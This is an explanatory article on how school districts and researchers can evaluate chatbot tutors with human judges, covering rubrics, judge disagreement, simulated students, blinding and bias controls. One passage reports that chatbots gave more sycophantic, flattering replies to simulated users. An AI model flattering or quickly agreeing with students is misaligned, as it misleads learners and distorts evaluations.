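# Evaluating chatbot tutors with human judges: rubrics, panels and disagreement

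## What human judges are asked to decide, and why their scores differ

A chatbot tutor is a program that teaches through written conversation. A student types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the program replies with an explanation, a hint, a correction or a question. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program that composes text after training on a very large body of writing. Schools choosing between tutors and companies revising them need to know whether one teaches better than another. A common way to find out is to ask people, often teachers, to score transcripts of the tutoring.

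The people who evaluate a chatbot tutor are the judges, and together they form a panel. Here, "tutor" means the chatbot, and a person who does the same work is a "human tutor". A judge may have to decide whether the tutor noticed the student's mistake, whether it gave the answer away, whether the student would know what to do next, or which of two tutors handled a student better. A question that judges score separately is a criterion, and a written set of criteria is a rubric. Some criteria are nearly factual, but others depend heavily on what the judge thinks good teaching is.

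### Why people do the judging

A machine can check a sum much more easily than it can check a reply to a student who got the sum wrong, because many different replies would do. If a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a teacher might ask her to draw both fractions, ask whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2, or tell her that the pieces must be the same size before she can add them. Older automatic measures such as BLEU count the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply written in advance, so if the reference reply asks for a drawing, the other two score close to zero. In *The AI Teacher Test* (2022), Tack and Piech set such measures aside because the measures presuppose a single correct reply. Such measures are also easy to trick. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a report on Google's LearnLM-Tutor, that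 a program that always answers "Hello" can score highly, and that putting "teacher:" in front of a reply can raise its score.

Measures that compare meaning instead of wording agree only weakly with experts' scores. One of them, BERTScore, compares a reply with a reference reply using a language model's numerical representation of the words. On *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring, its correlation with experts' scores was about 0.23, where 1 would be perfect correspondence. Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, tried measures that need no reference reply, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity to the student's question. They compared these with two experts' verdicts on 249 replies to students in a C++ course. The correlations were mostly between −0.30 and 0.30, and near zero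 for the accuracy of the tutor's guidance. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores tutoring in place of a person, can do much better. One given a rubric reached 0.725 on *MMTutorBench*, but that figure also measures agreement with experts' scores, so people still had to judge the replies first.

Judges need to check factual accuracy, but it is a poor way to choose between two competent tutors. Jurenka and colleagues had people verify the facts in replies from LearnLM-Tutor and from an ordinary Gemini model with tutoring instructions. The checkers fully verified 93% of LearnLM-Tutor's replies and 96% of Gemini's, a difference small enough to be chance. But educators who read pairs of conversations preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five questions, including which tutor better understood the student and which was more like an excellent human tutor. They had no preference on the fifth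 question, which was about accuracy.

The direct way to test a tutor is to measure whether students learn more from it. Few studies had done this when the Google team surveyed them, partly because real students are hard to recruit. Researchers have mostly relied on judges' scores instead.

What judges read and the criteria they use have changed quickly. In 2022 and 2023 they compared single replies. The AI Teacher Test set a human teacher's reply beside a chatbot's, and Tack, Kochmar and colleagues (2023), in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses*, ran a similar contest with snippets of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, then split the verdict on each reply into eight separately labelled criteria, none of which appeared in all four of the earlier schemes they compared. By then, Google's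 educators were scoring whole conversations as well as single turns. *TutorBench* (2025) has a separate rubric for each of its 1,490 samples, and work from 2026 fits the criteria more closely to the situation. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) takes its criteria from documented teaching cases, while Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, first asked teachers what was needed at a particular moment in a lesson, then had a language model score what the tutor did.

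### Two teachers read one conversation

Suppose a school district is choosing between two chatbot tutors for fractions, A and B. It recruits some of its teachers as judges. In one of the conversations they read, a student working with tutor A has just added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5.

Tutor A does not correct her. It asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, and she works out that it is less. It then asks whether that can be right, given that she started with 1/2 and added something. "No," she types, "so what do I do?" The tutor asks how she could make the pieces the same size. She types "idk". The tutor asks what the bottom number of a fraction means, and the record ends there.

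Mrs Hale gives this 5 out of 5. The tutor never did the student's thinking for her, and the student discovered for herself that her answer was impossible. Mrs Hale thinks she will remember that longer than a correction. Mr Brandt gives it 2. He liked the opening just as much, but when the student said she didn't know and asked outright for help, the tutor only asked her two more questions. He would have turned 1/2 into 3/6, shown her why, and let her try 1/3.

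Neither teacher has misread anything, and real chatbot tutors have shown both faults. Early versions of Google's tutor slowed and frustrated learners with needless questions, so Jurenka and colleagues steered later versions away from holding back. The later versions scored higher on asking questions appropriately but lower on not giving answers away too quickly. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite fault in more recent language models, which gave too much support when their instructions were little more than "tutor well", and rarely asked students to do harder thinking.

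Real judges disagree the way Hale and Brandt do. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) showed four judges two replies to a student who had made a mistake on an average-speed problem. In one, the tutor asked the student to test whether 60 miles an hour would get the driver there on time. In the other, the tutor said directly that only an hour was left and related this to the required speed. Three judges preferred the question and one preferred the direct reply, which Petukhova and Kochmar attribute to "differing pedagogical preferences". They add that the right choice would ideally depend on the student's confidence and persistence, which a judge can only guess at from a transcript.

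Their other result matters more to a district choosing between two decent products. The four judges agreed perfectly on 22 pairs of replies whose earlier scores were far apart. On 64 pairs whose scores were close, agreement fell to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These judges had computing degrees and were not recruited as teachers, but one would expect any judges to disagree most when the tutors are similar.

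Experienced teachers disagree about what a student needs even when the tutor is human. Zhang and colleagues gave maths teachers transcripts of human tutoring and asked which moments called for scaffolding, meaning temporary support that makes a task more manageable, and which called for a harder push. Where several teachers gave a view, they all agreed 68% of the time on scaffolding and 63% of the time on the harder push. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the teachers could have had slightly different points in the conversation in mind. A fractions lesson in Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a plain account of the same project, helps explain the rest. A human tutor asks what 4/4 means, the student answers only "four fourths", and the tutor supplies the rule that the same number over the same number equals 1. One teacher might find that timely, while another might want to know why the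 tutor didn't ask the student to draw it.

### Where the differences come from

At least seven factors affect a judge's score, including the judge's view of good teaching. An evaluator wants to keep some of these factors and remove others.

| Source of variation | In the district's comparison | What the evaluator wants |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor | A asks questions, B explains | Keep it: this is the thing to measure |
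| The scenario (the written situation behind a conversation: topic, student, goal, materials) | Adding unlike fractions is harder to teach than naming a half | Keep a range, the same range for both tutors |
| The student's behaviour | One student types out all her working, another types "idk" | Keep a range, and stop either tutor from getting the easier students |
| The criterion | Politeness is easier to achieve than finding the mistake | Keep it, and report criteria separately |
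| The judge's severity (a general tendency to score low or high) | One teacher never gives a 5 | Reduce it or correct for it |
| The judge's view of good teaching | Hale against Brandt | Keep it on record, but don't let it settle the result by accident |
| Inattention | A tired teacher ticks the left-hand box every time | Reduce it as far as possible |

Shin and colleagues wrote several of these sources into one equation. If *p* is the chance that a judge marks a criterion as met for a given reply, then

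$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b - s + \gamma v$$

where θ is the quality of the reply, *b* the difficulty of the criterion and *s* the severity of the judge. The last term covers the student: *v* is 1 if the student supplied enough information for a proper diagnosis and 0 if not, and γ is the difference this makes on that criterion. When the right-hand side is zero, *p* is 50%. Replace the judge with one who is a full unit more severe and *p* drops to 27%, though the tutor has done nothing different.

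In the study's own data, the two experts, who had trained together, differed little in severity. The gap was less than a tenth of a unit, or about two percentage points at the middle of the scale. Scores varied much more by criterion. The experts marked the tutor's guidance as accurate almost 89% of the time, but as relevant to the student's problem only about 40% of the time. An average over all the criteria would have hidden this difference. Results from two trained experts on a single programming assignment don't show how far apart a dozen busy teachers would be.

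The equation has no term for Mr Brandt's opinions, which matters because they can change the difference between the tutors' scores. If he were only a hard marker, he would take a point off both A and B, and the difference would stay the same as long as he scored both. But his preference for worked examples takes a point off A only, and subtracting his average won't correct for that. It also isn't obvious that the district should want to correct for it, since he may be right about the students he teaches.

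Judges can appear to differ in their judgment when they are actually applying different criteria. The rubric for human tutors in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) gives 0 for pointing out a student's error directly and 1 for asking the student to explain or think again. One of Maurya and colleagues' eight criteria rewards a reply for accurately pointing to the mistake. "You added the bottom numbers" would therefore score 0 on the first rubric but meet this criterion. Two judges who each have one of these rules in mind will disagree about the reply, however carefully they read it.

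Other disagreements come from plain mistakes. In an example from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), an AI judge gave a tutor credit for a probing question although the tutor had supplied the answer in the same turn. The human judge correctly gave no credit, because the rubric expressly excludes such questions. No such rule settles the average-speed case. Inattention can also affect scores. Tack and Piech dropped seven of their 120 judges for favoring replies in a particular position. Experts can disagree even when the criteria are specific. On Scale AI's *TutorBench*, which uses criteria tailored to each sample, the average rate of agreement between human experts was 0.75.

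### Reliability, validity and three kinds of fairness

The questions judges are asked and the differences between their scores affect a result's reliability and validity, as educational testing uses those terms. Reliability is how far the scores would stay the same with other judges or other conversations, and validity is how far the scores support the claim based on them.

A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the district's teachers count the questions each tutor asks. Any two of them will get nearly the same number, and if tutor A asks questions consistently, new conversations will give a similar count. The score is highly reliable, but it is close to worthless as evidence that A teaches fractions better, because a tutor can keep asking questions of a student who stopped following some time ago. The same count would be valid evidence that A asks more questions than B, because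 validity depends on the claim a score is used to support. Ai2 is right to say that its own scores measure tutor behaviour and not learning. Validity also requires reliability. If A wins with one set of teachers and loses with the next, the scores can't support any general claim about A.

People who argue about whether an evaluation was fair often mean different things by "fair". It can mean that the tutors were tested under equal conditions. If tutor A's conversations come from students who show their working and tutor B's come from students who type "idk", the district has mostly compared the students rather than the tutors.

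Disagreement can also mean that no single judge's taste decides the result. Three teachers who think like Mrs Hale would all pick A, while three who think like Mr Brandt might all pick B, so high agreement doesn't rule out a result that depends on the judges' shared taste. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that their own judges' ranking of what makes a good reply might differ for teachers with other philosophies or students of other ages.

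The remaining sense of fairness is that the range of students and subjects tested has to match the claim. (Whether a tutor treats different groups of students equally well is a separate question, which *EduFair-Bench* addresses.) If every scenario has a confident student adding two fractions, the district has learned little about students who are still learning English, or about dividing fractions, even if the conditions were equal and the panel was varied. It can then add scenarios or make a smaller claim. "Our teachers preferred A for confident students adding fractions" might be a fair claim on evidence that could not support "A is the better fractions tutor".

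## Choosing what the judges see and keeping the comparison equal

What the judges should read depends on the claim the district wants to make. If the claim is that one tutor responds better to wrong answers, the judges need many single replies to wrong answers. Showing that one tutor gets a struggling student through a fractions exercise requires conversations long enough for the student to struggle.

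Which version of the tutor to test also depends on the claim. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for planning evaluations of AI systems that people work with, separates the language model from the whole product, which includes the screen and the code between the student and the model. It also separates tests of a system's own abilities from tests of what it achieves in real use, and experts' opinions from those of the intended users. Teachers who read transcripts of a tutor for ten-year-olds are experts testing its abilities. The district is buying products, so it should collect conversations from A and B as its students would use them, with each company's own settings. A researcher asking which language model makes the better tutor should instead give both models the same instructions.

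### One reply, a few turns or a whole conversation

The smallest thing a judge can score is a single reply to an existing dialogue. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut tutoring dialogues off just before a tutor's turn and have each model write that turn. An evaluator then marks it as a win, tie or loss against the turn in the original dialogue. Every model responds to the same student messages, so a difference in the scores can't come from the student.

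But both tutors have to continue a lesson that neither of them taught, and B might never have let the student get into that muddle. The judges also never see what happens when the student answers "idk". Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt both liked tutor A's opening question. If the district had shown them only that reply, they would have agreed, and the district would have missed the part of A's teaching they disagree about.

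Judges who read whole conversations can see whether a tutor notices that its approach isn't working. In *PATS* (2026), a study of tutors that adapt to students' personalities, four teachers compared a total of 40 pairs of complete dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair covered the same task with a simulated student of the same personality. Researchers can hold little else constant across whole conversations, because the two lessons diverge after the tutors' first replies.

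A compromise is to start from a fixed point in a real lesson and let the tutor carry on for a few turns. Zhang and colleagues give the tutor a real transcript up to a moment that teachers picked out, then collect three turns from the tutor, with two from a simulated student in between. Three turns are enough to show a plan, such as breaking a problem into steps, but too few for the lesson to move on to new content. They also can't show how the tutor would open a lesson or whether it would have reached that moment. For Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, teachers deliberately flagged places where the tutoring could have gone better, so a score on those moments doesn't estimate how well a tutor does across an ordinary lesson.

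For the district's claim, the judges should rely mainly on whole conversations, with a few fixed points as a check. An obvious one is the moment when the student types "No, so what do I do?" If B can continue from there, Mr Brandt can see whether it handles the same student any better. Some commercial products won't continue a conversation they didn't start, and for those the district has to rely on whole conversations alone.

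### Where the student's side comes from

Real transcripts include the mistakes students actually make and show how little they write. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used maths chats between middle-school students and human tutors in which the average student turn was 4.11 words long. Real transcripts work for judging single replies and for supplying the conversation up to a fixed point, but not for a whole new conversation, because a recorded student can't answer a new tutor.

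Adults who play students can answer the tutor and follow a written brief, but they already know the maths. A teacher pretending to believe that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has to decide when to stop pretending, and she may stop sooner for a tutor whose style she likes.

Language models can also play the student, at almost no cost and as often as the evaluator wants, but they tend to be unconvincing. When Scarlatos and colleagues simply instructed a model to act as a student, its answers were correct too often and too polished, with one version averaging 10.89 words a turn. Where the real student had made a mistake, the prompted models made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time, and even a model given a summary of that student's behaviour did so only 19% of the time. Training smaller models on real dialogues brought their style much closer to the students' but barely helped them reproduce the mistakes.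 Zhang and colleagues' simulated students also succeeded unnaturally often, even though they could see the real student's whole transcript. If a simulated student in a fractions lesson drops its misconception at the first hint, any tutor that gives hints will look better than it is.

Other results are more encouraging. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) reports a blind test in which four education experts chose a simulator's responses 41.7% of the time and real students' responses 42.1% of the time. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which draws on 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, simulated users with detailed profiles rated the assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7 on maths tutoring. These findings are compatible with the others, because a turn can pass for a student's without containing that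 student's mistake, and unrealistic simulated students can still rank tutors in roughly the right order.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four general chatbots and then repeated the experiment with simulated versions of the same people. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same overall order, but the chatbots' replies to them were different. On ten-point scales, the replies were 1.25 points more opinionated, 0.85 points more specific and 0.41 points more sycophantic, meaning more flattering and quicker to agree. If tutors change in the same way, judges who read conversations with simulated students will see somewhat different behaviour from what real students would get.

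Simulated students are also usually cooperative, unlike many real students. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, ran five tutors with simulated students who were engaged, guessing to get through, stuck on one skill, off task, or a mixture of these. The tutors ranked in the same order with every type of student, and their scores changed by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an AI judge did most of the scoring, and its relevance scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's until Meng and Lin rewrote the criterion, so the district should still include students who guess or go off task.

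Conversations with live students are the most realistic, but they are also the hardest to keep equal. If tutor A teaches a student common denominators on Monday, she will be easier for tutor B to teach on the same problem on Tuesday. To avoid this, the district would have to divide many students between the tutors at random, or give each student two different problems and vary which tutor comes first. I expect most districts to manage only a handful of live sessions for a first comparison, but these are still useful for checking whether the adults playing students sound like real students.

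### When the judges are partly scoring the student

If tutor A's student types "idk" and tutor B's writes out all her working, the judges will probably credit B for drawing her out, and they may be right. But the teacher playing the student may have just done the same problem with A and been quicker the second time. The district can't ignore the student's half of the conversation, because a good tutor gets more out of a student, and that is part of what the district wants to measure. A single pair of conversations can't separate the tutor's influence from differences in how the teacher played the student.

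Small differences early in a conversation may also grow. When Kirk and colleagues followed conversations turn by turn, a more sycophantic message from the user predicted a more sycophantic reply from the chatbot, and the chatbot's reply in turn predicted the user's next message. Each link was weak, but the effects could add up over the many turns of a tutoring conversation.

The same person should play the student with both tutors, start with the same message and follow the same written plan. Several people should play each scenario, so that the result doesn't depend on one person having a bad day. Judges can also rate how closely the student kept to the plan, so that the district can compare those ratings between A and B. If A's students strayed from the plan more often, the district should re-examine the tutors' scores.

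Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests comparing opening replies as well as whole conversations. Participants first chose between four chatbots' replies to the same message, then talked to all four and ranked them. The chatbots finished in the same order both times, so differences in how the conversations developed are unlikely to explain the ranking. If A won on opening replies but lost on whole conversations, the district would have reason to examine the later turns, and the students in them, before choosing B.

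### The LearnLM study of December 2024

The most complete worked example is Google's paper *LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024). It compares the LearnLM model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training for teaching, with the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are out of date, but the procedure is still worth copying.

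The team first asked education companies, schools and Google's own product teams how they wanted to use AI for teaching. It turned the answers into a template, which staff members used to write 49 scenarios. Two of these staff members had years of experience teaching students and training teachers. The team then checked the full set for gaps in subjects, goals and types of student. In one scenario, a student wants a quick fix for a Python program that miscounts letters. In another, a bored high-school student has to explain the skull in *Hamlet* by tomorrow and keeps changing the subject.

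The template has nine fields. The district could fill them in like this for its fractions problem:

| Field | The district's entry |
|---|---|
| Subject area | Mathematics |
| Subtopic | Adding fractions with different denominators |
| Setting | Classroom |
| Learning goal | Homework help |
| Materials | A worksheet with the question 1/2 + 1/3 |
| Student's persona | Gives short answers, shows working only when asked, wants to finish |
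| Opening message | "is it 2/5" |
| Conversation plan | You add the tops and add the bottoms. Stop doing this only when the tutor has given you a reason you could repeat to a friend. If two questions in a row leave you stuck, type "idk" and ask what to do. |
| Instructions to the tutor | Each product's own settings, with the same school year selected |

The role-player follows rules in the conversation plan for when to give up the mistake and when to get stuck, so that she doesn't decide differently for A and B.

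Tutors with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience played the students, after a short training session and a quiz. Each tutor acted out the same scenario with two unlabeled systems in random order, one of which was always LearnLM. Both systems received the same instructions, materials and opening message. Each conversation had to last at least ten turns, five on each side.

Separate reviewers with the same qualifications then read the transcripts. Each reviewer got a random scenario and a random pair of conversations by one role-player, answered questions about each conversation, and compared the two. About three reviewers read each pair. The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments. The sizes of the two groups are uncertain because the paper's overview lists 186 role-players and 248 reviewers, while its detailed methods list 168 and 228, with no explanation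 for the difference.

Before scoring the tutor, reviewers rated whether the "student" had kept to the persona. By their average ratings, the role-players did so in 93.2% of transcripts. This is good evidence that the role-players took the job seriously, but it doesn't show that they were equally easy to teach in both conversations, since one student can learn faster than another who fits the same persona.

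The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three competitors, with average preference strengths of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The role-players also preferred it to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either of the others. In a smaller trial with medical scenarios, nine physicians who teach consistently favoured LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro after reading the transcripts, while the 18 medical students who had talked to both had no decisive preference. Reading a lesson is a different experience from taking part in it, so evaluators should decide in advance which group's judgements they will base their claim on.

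Giving every system the same instructions can still favor one of them. Google had trained LearnLM specifically to follow detailed teaching instructions, and Google staff wrote the instructions in the scenarios. This was a fair test of which model best follows such instructions, but it is weaker evidence about which would teach best for a school that doesn't write any.

### Hiding the tutors' identities

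A teacher who has used B for a year already has an opinion of it, so the judges shouldn't know which tutor they are reading. Neutral labels are an easy way to hide the name. In *ToST* (2026), seven mathematics instructors and graduate students rated dialogues from five systems in random order, under labels such as "System A". A tutor's style is much harder to hide, because the judges will soon recognise B if it opens every message with praise and a rocket emoji.

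The district should remove product names, logos and standard greetings but leave the rest of the wording unchanged, because a tutor's manner is part of its teaching. It should also give the tutors new labels in every match-up, as Kirk and colleagues did in every round of their experiment, so that judges can't carry an opinion of "Tutor 1" from one match-up to the next. After the scoring, it can ask the judges to guess which product each tutor was. If most of them guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the district should report that with the result.

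Judges who don't know which tutor they are rating can still be influenced by how its text appears on screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When a chatbot had answered the same question before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also rated the instant version less complete and more often incorrect, though the wording was identical. These were general questions, not tutoring, but the effect is too large to ignore. The district's judges should read finished transcripts in one common layout. The people playing students will see each product's real delivery, which is another reason to keep their ratings separate from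 the readers'.

### Order, length and formatting

Position on the screen had a smaller effect. If position didn't matter, each of the four chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment should have been ranked best 25% of the time, and the one in the last position was ranked best 28.6% of the time. The simulated users had a much stronger bias toward the first position, ranking the chatbot there best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. Since the direction of the bias can change with the judge, balancing the order is safer than guessing at a correction.

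Suppose the district's judges choose whichever conversation they read second 54% of the time, even when the two are equally good. If they always read A first, B gets an undeserved eight-point lead. Having half the judges read each match-up in the opposite order cancels out this advantage. The district has to balance the order for both the role-players and the readers. The LearnLM team describes a random order only for the role-players.

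Length is harder to handle, because a longer reply may be better. In Kirk and colleagues' data, each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. At that rate, a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen about 61% of the time. The replies averaged only around 300 characters, so 100 more was a large addition. The study didn't vary length at random, so the figure may partly reflect what the extra words said. Still, adjusting for length considerably reduced the differences between the chatbots.

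The LearnLM study found no clear overall relationship between length and quality, although the systems' averages ranged from 130 to 179 words a turn. Its expert reviewers may have cared less about length, or replies of that size may already have been long enough. The district shouldn't cut B's replies to match A's, because rambling to a ten-year-old is a teaching fault that the judges ought to see. It should report each tutor's average length and check whether the winner still wins in comparisons where the lengths were similar.

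The same reasoning applies to formatting. If A's fractions appear as raw code in the transcript only because someone copied them badly, the district should repair them, but in a comparison of products it should leave the code in if students see it too. The district should also decide before scoring starts whether to keep bold type and bullet points. One of the LearnLM study's 29 criteria rewards tutors for using bullet points and other formatting to break up information, so removing the formatting would take away something that judges using that criterion have to score.

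### Settings, versions and a fixed list

The instructions given to a tutor can change its behaviour a great deal. When Ai2 replaced a general request to tutor well with an explanation of when to support students and when to challenge them, every score rose. If a district let B's sales engineer adjust B for the trial but left A on its default settings, the comparison would partly measure the engineer's work. The district can leave both tutors on their defaults or give each company the same chance to adjust its own tutor. Either way, it should keep a record of the settings.

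The district should also record each tutor's version and the date of each conversation, because companies can update a tutor without changing its name. The LearnLM paper lists dated versions for this reason and warns that every competitor had changed since the test. If a product doesn't display its version, the district can use the conversation date instead. It should collect A's and B's conversations over the same few days and save them all. If B changes halfway through, the district should report results from the old and new versions separately.

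Finally, the district should fix the list of scenarios, and the number of conversations for each, before anyone sees a score. Suppose B wins 11 of 20 scenarios and A wins 9. Somebody who likes A then notices that three of B's wins involved rather unrealistic students. Without those three, A leads 9 to 8. The objection might be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for it if A had been ahead.

Rules for dropping conversations need the same treatment. Technical errors affected about 6.7% of the conversations in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and the team accounted for them in its analysis and checked whether other ways of handling them changed the results. When a district is buying a product, a crash should count against the tutor, because students would experience it too. But if a role-player forgets the persona, the district should drop both of her conversations in the match-up, and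 whoever decides this shouldn't know how the judges scored them.

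## Writing criteria that different judges read the same way

Once the district has its conversations, it has to tell the judges what to look for. It might start with a line such as "The tutor adapts to the student's level". Hardly any teacher would object to that, and real rubrics contain similar lines. Reviewers in *LearnLM*, for example, rated how far they agreed that the tutor's explanations were "appropriate for the level of the student".

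Teachers can all accept a criterion like "adapts to the student's level" and still mean different things by it. In the last part of the conversation with tutor A, the student types "No, so what do I do?" The tutor asks how she could make the pieces the same size, she types "idk", and the tutor asks what the bottom number of a fraction means. Mrs Hale gives this part 4 out of 5 because the tutor moved to an easier question. Mr Brandt gives it 2 because the student was lost and the tutor didn't explain anything. Mrs Hale takes "level" to mean how hard the questions are, while Mr Brandt takes it to mean how much help the student needs. Their average of 3 reflects neither teacher's opinion and doesn't show the district what the tutor did.

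### Turning a quality into a rule

The district should first state the quality narrowly enough that someone could disagree with it, such as "When the student can't do a step, the tutor helps her until she can." This leaves out other things "adapts" might mean, such as speeding up for a student who finds the work easy or using words that a ten-year-old knows. If the district cares about those, each needs its own criterion. The *LearnLM* team had to split some statements in its earlier rubric because they covered two things at once.

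The next job is to find acts that a judge can see in the transcript. Whether the student ends up able to do the step depends partly on the person playing her, so it is a poor thing to score the tutor on. But the transcript does show when she got stuck and what the tutor wrote next. A first draft of the rule could therefore have two steps:

1. Is the student stuck in this message? She is if she says she doesn't know, asks for help or for the answer, or repeats a mistake the tutor has already dealt with. If she isn't stuck, write "n/a" and move on.
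2. Does the tutor's next reply make the step easier for her? Write "yes" or "no". Asking the same question in other words is a "no".

*EduFair-Bench*, which tests whether tutors treat different groups of students equally well, has short decision procedures like this for four of its five criteria. They are most useful when two judges disagree, because the judges can look for the step where their answers diverged. That is much easier if each judge recorded which part of the rule decided the score. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), a proposal for labelling data, points out that judges usually keep no such record, so nobody can later tell which guideline a label was based on.

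### When a criterion doesn't apply

If judges can't write "n/a" when a criterion doesn't apply, they have to invent a score. Suppose tutor B explains so clearly that its students get stuck in only 2 of 20 conversations, and it helps them well both times. B scores 10% on helping stuck students if the judges write "no" for the other 18 conversations, but 100% if they write "n/a". Because that 100% is based on only two cases, the district should always report the number of cases behind each percentage.

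Judges can also use "n/a" to avoid a difficult decision. *LearnLM* required reviewers who chose it to give a reason, such as that the tutor had no opportunity to do what the criterion described, or that doing it would have made no sense in that conversation. The district should require a reason too, and should record "n/a" as letters rather than a number. *EduFair-Bench* uses −1, which a spreadsheet will average with the real scores unless someone removes it first.

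Evaluators sometimes leave out the "not applicable" code because they expect the criterion to apply everywhere. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 50 teams built programs to predict human judges' labels for tutors' replies. The organisers had chosen dialogues in which the student makes a mistake or is confused, so the judges could only answer "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to whether the tutor identified it. In the dialogue where the programs did worst, a student has to share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies among seven people. The student correctly gets 6, 9 and 3 per person, then rejects the answer because the three numbers are different.

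The student's numbers are right, but the student has misread the question, so it isn't obvious what the mistake is. One tutor explained the misreading and said that 6, 9 and 3 was correct, and the judges marked it as not identifying a mistake. Another tutor said there had been "a misunderstanding in the question" and was marked as identifying one. A definition of "mistake" might have prevented this inconsistency.

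*EduFair-Bench* defines "mistake", and its human judges use the same definition for several criteria. A student who commits to a wrong conclusion has made a mistake. An unsure student who commits to nothing has also made one, since the tutor ought to step in. Asking a clarifying question doesn't count as a mistake. Under the paper's instructions for its AI judge, however, a student who only expresses uncertainty has made no mistake, so the human judges could count an "idk" as a mistake when the AI judge doesn't. All judges should get important definitions in exactly the same words.

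### Anchors, a pilot and a rewrite

Even a careful definition leaves borderline cases, and the best way to deal with them is to give judges anchors, which are example replies with their labels. For their test set, MRBench, Maurya and colleagues gave judges a page of anchors for the guidance criterion. It shows four replies to a student who has worked out the price of apples wrongly. Two are labelled "yes": one asks the student for the cost of the full 3 kg, and the other points out that $6 is the price of 3 kg, not 1 kg. A reply that gives a wrong price is labelled "to some extent", and one that only praises the student is labelled "no". Because all four replies answer the same message, the differences between them are easy to see, and the two "yes" replies show that there is more than one way to get the top label.

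Anchors for clear cases don't help much, and the district won't know which cases are unclear until some judges have tried the rule. The trial can be small. Maurya and colleagues piloted their criteria on eight dialogues, and *EduFair-Bench* used 18 conversations. The judges should score separately before they discuss the items, and the evaluator can then go straight to the items where their scores differ.

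Suppose Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt try the draft rule on tutor A. They agree that the student is stuck when she types "idk". But Mrs Hale says that asking about the bottom number makes the step easier, and Mr Brandt says it doesn't. The words "make the step easier" have let their old disagreement back in. The district could pick a winner, but it would do better to replace the second step with two plainer questions:

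- *New help.* Does the reply contain something she can use on this step and hasn't had before, such as a drawing, a worked example, a fact, or part of the step done for her?
- *Easier question.* Does the reply contain a smaller question whose answer she needs for this step?

The phrase "whose answer she needs" borrows from *EduFair-Bench*, where asking what happens when the coronary arteries get blocked counts as a step towards the solution, while asking whether the student has heard of them doesn't. The district can then write anchors for replies to "idk":

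| Tutor's reply | New help | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| "Have another think. How could you make the pieces the same size?" | No | No |
| "Fractions are tricky! You're doing really well." | No | No |
| "What does the bottom number of a fraction mean?" | No | Yes |
| "1/2 is the same as 3/6. How many sixths is 1/3?" | Yes | Yes |
| "1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6, so the answer is 5/6." | Yes | No |

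Both teachers now write "no" and "yes" for tutor A's last reply. They may disagree again about the reply before it. By asking "How could you make the pieces the same size?", the tutor also tells the student that the pieces have to be the same size, which nobody had told her. The district decides that a fact inside a question counts as new help and adds the reply to the anchors. In this exchange, tutor A gave new help at one of the two moments when the student was stuck and asked an easier question at both.

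Mrs Hale still thinks an easier question was the right response to "idk", and Mr Brandt still doesn't. But they now agree about what the tutor did, and the district can count it across all the conversations. The last row of the table shows that these two questions aren't enough. A tutor that gives the answer gets a "yes" for new help, so the rubric needs another criterion for whether the student has anything left to do.

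### Testing the rules on new conversations

After the last rewrite, the district should freeze the rules and test them on conversations that nobody has discussed. In *EduFair-Bench*, three researchers in AI for education refined the rules in four workshops, using 180 tutor turns. They then froze the rules but tested them on the same turns, which they labelled without discussing the labels. Their agreement was very high. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 1.00 for recognising the mistake and for tone, 0.93 for giving the answer away, and 0.81 each for breaking the problem into steps and leaving the student something to do.

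But the researchers had used the same 180 turns to refine the rules. If a turn had caused an argument in a workshop, the final rules probably covered it, and the judges may have remembered what they decided. The alphas show that three people who wrote the rules could apply them consistently to familiar material. Teachers new to the rules would probably agree less on new conversations, and the paper gives no figure for their agreement.

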